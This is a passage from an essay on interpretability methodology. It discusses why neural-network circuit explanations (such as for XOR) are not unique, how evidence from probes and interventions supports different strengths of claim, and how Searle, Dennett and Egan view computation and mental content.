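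### Ways to narrow the choice

One reply is to restrict the matching to rotations or other linear maps. As with linear probes, the justification is that a single unit can read a direction without further processing. Sutter and colleagues also found that the linear maps' scores on the largest Pythia model rose during training as the model's performance improved, while a complex map scored almost perfectly throughout. They were inclined to trust the linear result but admitted that they could not justify this formally. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may have learned part of the task.

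Geiger and colleagues give an example that is much stronger evidence against unrestricted matching. In it, a circuit for the two-pair task computes the answer from all four objects in one step. Another part of the circuit computes whether the first pair match, but nothing else uses its result. If any translation is allowed, the circuit still implements the algorithm that checks each pair and compares the results. The translation maps the unused part to the result for the first pair, and a combination of that part and the final answer to the result for the second.

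If an experimenter changes only the idle part, the answer does not change. To get the effect that the algorithm predicts for setting the first judgement to "same", she must also replace the part that computes the answer with one that uses only the second pair, which means rebuilding the circuit instead of testing it. Geiger and colleagues still accept this as an implementation, because the translation gives full control over the circuit, but they doubt that it makes a good explanation. For a claim about use, the example seems a good reason to reject such translations, because the idle part can be decoded even though nothing in the original circuit uses it.

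Restricting the map does not guarantee a single explanation, however. Méloux and colleagues allowed no rotation at all, and still found 159 matchings.

Requiring maps to succeed on new inputs is more effective at ruling out the elaborate ones. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps for the sentence task on names that had not appeared in training, the maps mostly failed. Geiger and colleagues think this kind of prediction makes an explanation good. If a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by judging each pair, she should also be able to solve it with arrows once she can tell up from down. If she can't, the explanation was wrong or too broad.

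But XOR has only four inputs, and every explanation that Méloux and colleagues found already gets all four right. The only new cases to predict would be inputs such as 0.5, for which XOR is undefined. An experimenter might instead train the network further and see which explanation best predicts what it learns quickly. Geiger and colleagues mention further learning as something a good explanation should predict, but Méloux and colleagues did not test this.

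Preferring the simplest explanation also helps in extreme cases, since it rules out a map that needs a large neural network of its own to find the steps of a three-line algorithm. The preference is less convincing among the small circuits, because a trained network may not work in the simplest way. Méloux and colleagues ask why anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node, and in their experiments choosing the simplest still left more than one explanation.

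One can also accept more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. Someone who wants to control a network may need only an explanation that lets them predict the effect of each change, and both explanations of the two-unit network do this.

### A circuit or the circuit

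Giving up uniqueness changes what researchers can claim about their results. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) matches kinds of evidence to kinds of claim, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between association, intervention and counterfactuals. Its main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

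| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal from a layer | Refusal is decodable there | The model uses that information |
| Changing the layer changes how often the model refuses | The layer affects refusal on the prompts tested | This is the only mechanism, or it works on new prompts |
| For one prompt, a certain change would have caused refusal | The change would have worked in that case | It would work for other prompts |

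A second problem, identifiability, remains even with the right kind of evidence. If an experiment's results fit several explanations, they support only what all of those explanations have in common. Finding a circuit that computes XOR shows that such a circuit exists, but to call it *the* circuit, a researcher must rule out the others or say which differences between them do not matter.

Which differences matter depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may require finding only the group of directions that a concept shares with related concepts, while editing a single fact requires separating it from related facts.

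What an experimenter can distinguish also depends on what she can do to the system. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one of them magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet separates them. The evidence depends on the observer's tools, but one filing was magnetised all along. The two accounts of the XOR network are a different case, because the experimenter already knows every weight and can make any change she likes.

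Joshi and colleagues may be too strict about counterfactuals. They say that swapping activations cannot establish what would have happened on a particular run without a further model of what stays fixed. But a neural network usually computes the same thing every time it gets the same input, so an experimenter can rerun the prompt with one activation changed and observe the result. The difficulty remains if we ask what the model would have done if it had not represented the user as annoyed, because many different changes to the activations could count as removing that representation.

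In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. Typically, a paper reported a probe result as what a model "encodes", or a swap as having found "the circuit". A language model did the main labelling, and a check of 43 claims against the papers found that 16 percent needed correction. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers use "encodes" by convention, without intending such a strong claim.

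### Searle, Dennett and Egan

Philosophers disagree about what it means that some choice remains. John Searle thought that computation always depends on an observer. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he separates this issue from his earlier argument that the mind is not a program because symbols alone do not produce meaning. He also claimed, much as Putnam did, that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar, as Shagrir recounts in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*. His main argument, which does not depend on the wall, is that computation is the manipulation of symbols and nothing in physics makes a state a symbol. As Preston quotes him, "the really deep problem is that syntax is essentially an observer-relative notion".

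The XOR network illustrates Searle's point. Suppose someone relabels every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, in the inputs as well as the output. The network now gives 1 when its inputs are the same, which is the opposite function, and its OR gate now counts as an AND gate. The network itself has not changed, and on Searle's view it computed neither function until someone assigned the labels. Méloux and colleagues left out such relabellings because they would have trivially inflated the count of explanations.

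The best objection is that the observer assigns only the labels here. Under either set of labels, the network gives the same output whenever its two inputs are equal, and setting unit 2 to zero when both inputs are high changes that output. Chalmers's requirements concern dependencies of this kind, which people can discover and be wrong about. Searle replied that tighter definitions of computation do not help, since they still apply to symbols. That reply may save his claim about the word "computation", but it does not show that an experimenter who finds a dependence between two parts of a network created it.

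Daniel Dennett gave predictive success more weight. Geiger and colleagues quote his 1978 remark that the content of a vehicle must be "a function of its function in the system". In "Real Patterns" (1991), he argued that a pattern is real if it allows someone to describe or predict the data more briefly than by listing them. The description can leave out some detail and get some cases wrong. Two people might find different patterns in the same data, accept different rates of error, and both make money by betting on what comes next. Dennett saw no need for a further fact to settle which of them was right.

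This gives a good reason to dismiss Putnam's mapping, which takes as long to state as a list of the rock's states and doesn't predict what the rock will do at 12:08. A map that fails on new names is little better. The gates in an XOR network are a harder case. A truth table with four lines already predicts the output, so the gates add something only if they predict what happens after an intervention. Many different sets of gates predict this equally well, and Dennett could accept them all as real.

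But Dennett's standard does not require the system to use the pattern. Aamir and Adil's direction in Llama-3.1-8B would count as real, although they found no evidence that the model depends on it. One can tighten the standard by also requiring a pattern to predict the effects of interventions, but then the standard becomes a version of causal abstraction and leaves the same choices open.

In "How to Think about Mental Content" (2014), Frances Egan argues that a computational theory of a system says which mathematical function it computes. In her view, theorists add a gloss, an account of what the system's states are about in the outside world, to show how computing that function helps with the ability they want to explain. Different questions may call for different glosses. An ecologist could say that the frog's signal is about food, and a physiologist that it is about small dark moving things,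 without either being wrong about the frog.

For a neural network, the weighted sums would belong to the theory, while "north", "true" and "annoyed" would be glosses. This explains why researchers can agree on every measurement and still argue about the labels. The distinction fits Othello-GPT less well, because "mine" passed a test that "black" would have failed. Egan could answer that the test showed which quantity the network computes, and that "mine" is only a convenient name for it.

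Egan's account then depends on the mathematical function being settled before anyone adds a gloss. The weights do settle it for the network as a whole, because they fix the output for every input. But researchers rarely explain a network by listing its weights. When they describe a unit more simply, as an OR gate or an AND gate, they have to choose between functions that fit the same activations. The simplified mathematics therefore already involves the kind of choice that Egan allows in the gloss.
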